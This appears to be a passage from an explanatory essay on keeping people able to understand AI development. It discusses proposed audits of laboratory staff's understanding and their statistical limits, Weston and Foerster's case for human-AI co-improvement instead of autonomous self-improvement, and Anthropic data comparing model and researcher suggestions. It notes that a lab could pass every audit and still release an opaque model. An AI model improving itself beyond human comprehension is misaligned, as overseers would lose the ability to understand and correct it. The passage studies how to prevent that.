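If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single project that nobody understands, and one such project might do serious harm.

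The proposal requires much less understanding of the trained network. Staff must thoroughly understand the architecture, the code and the process, and be familiar with the results, but they need not explain the model's behavior any better than experts in the field generally can. This makes the audits feasible, because nobody could pass a stricter one, but a laboratory could pass every audit and still release a model that is opaque to its makers. The audits would protect people's understanding of how they make the machines, which the growing use of AI in research now also threatens.

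No leading laboratory has tried the idea. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training and setting up access. They admit that finding no problems could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were poor at detecting ignorance. They also expect companies under competitive pressure to try to weaken the rules, and favour eventually making the audits compulsory.

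### People and AI improving together

Audits can slow development until people catch up. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, want to keep people from falling behind. They argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself alone and build AI that is good at doing research with people. Developers would create benchmarks for this skill and train AI for it, as they already do for programming. People and machines would choose problems, design experiments and study failures together, and each would improve the other's understanding. The researchers expect this to be safer than leaving people out, and also faster, because people and machines are good at different things.

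Anthropic's records give some support to the claim that people and models have different strengths. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A researcher and a model working together would do better than either alone if they could tell whose suggestion to follow. However, the score for the first group of moments had been 51% about five months earlier, so the human contribution may not last.

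Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. They hope people will have learned enough along the way to guide it. In the earlier model of levels, this means using each machine to raise the level of design that people can comprehend. Nobody has measured whether working with AI does this, and the experiments with programmers suggest that ordinary use can have the opposite effect. If machines eventually work faster without people, a developer that keeps people involved so that they keep understanding the work will progress more slowly than rivals that don't.
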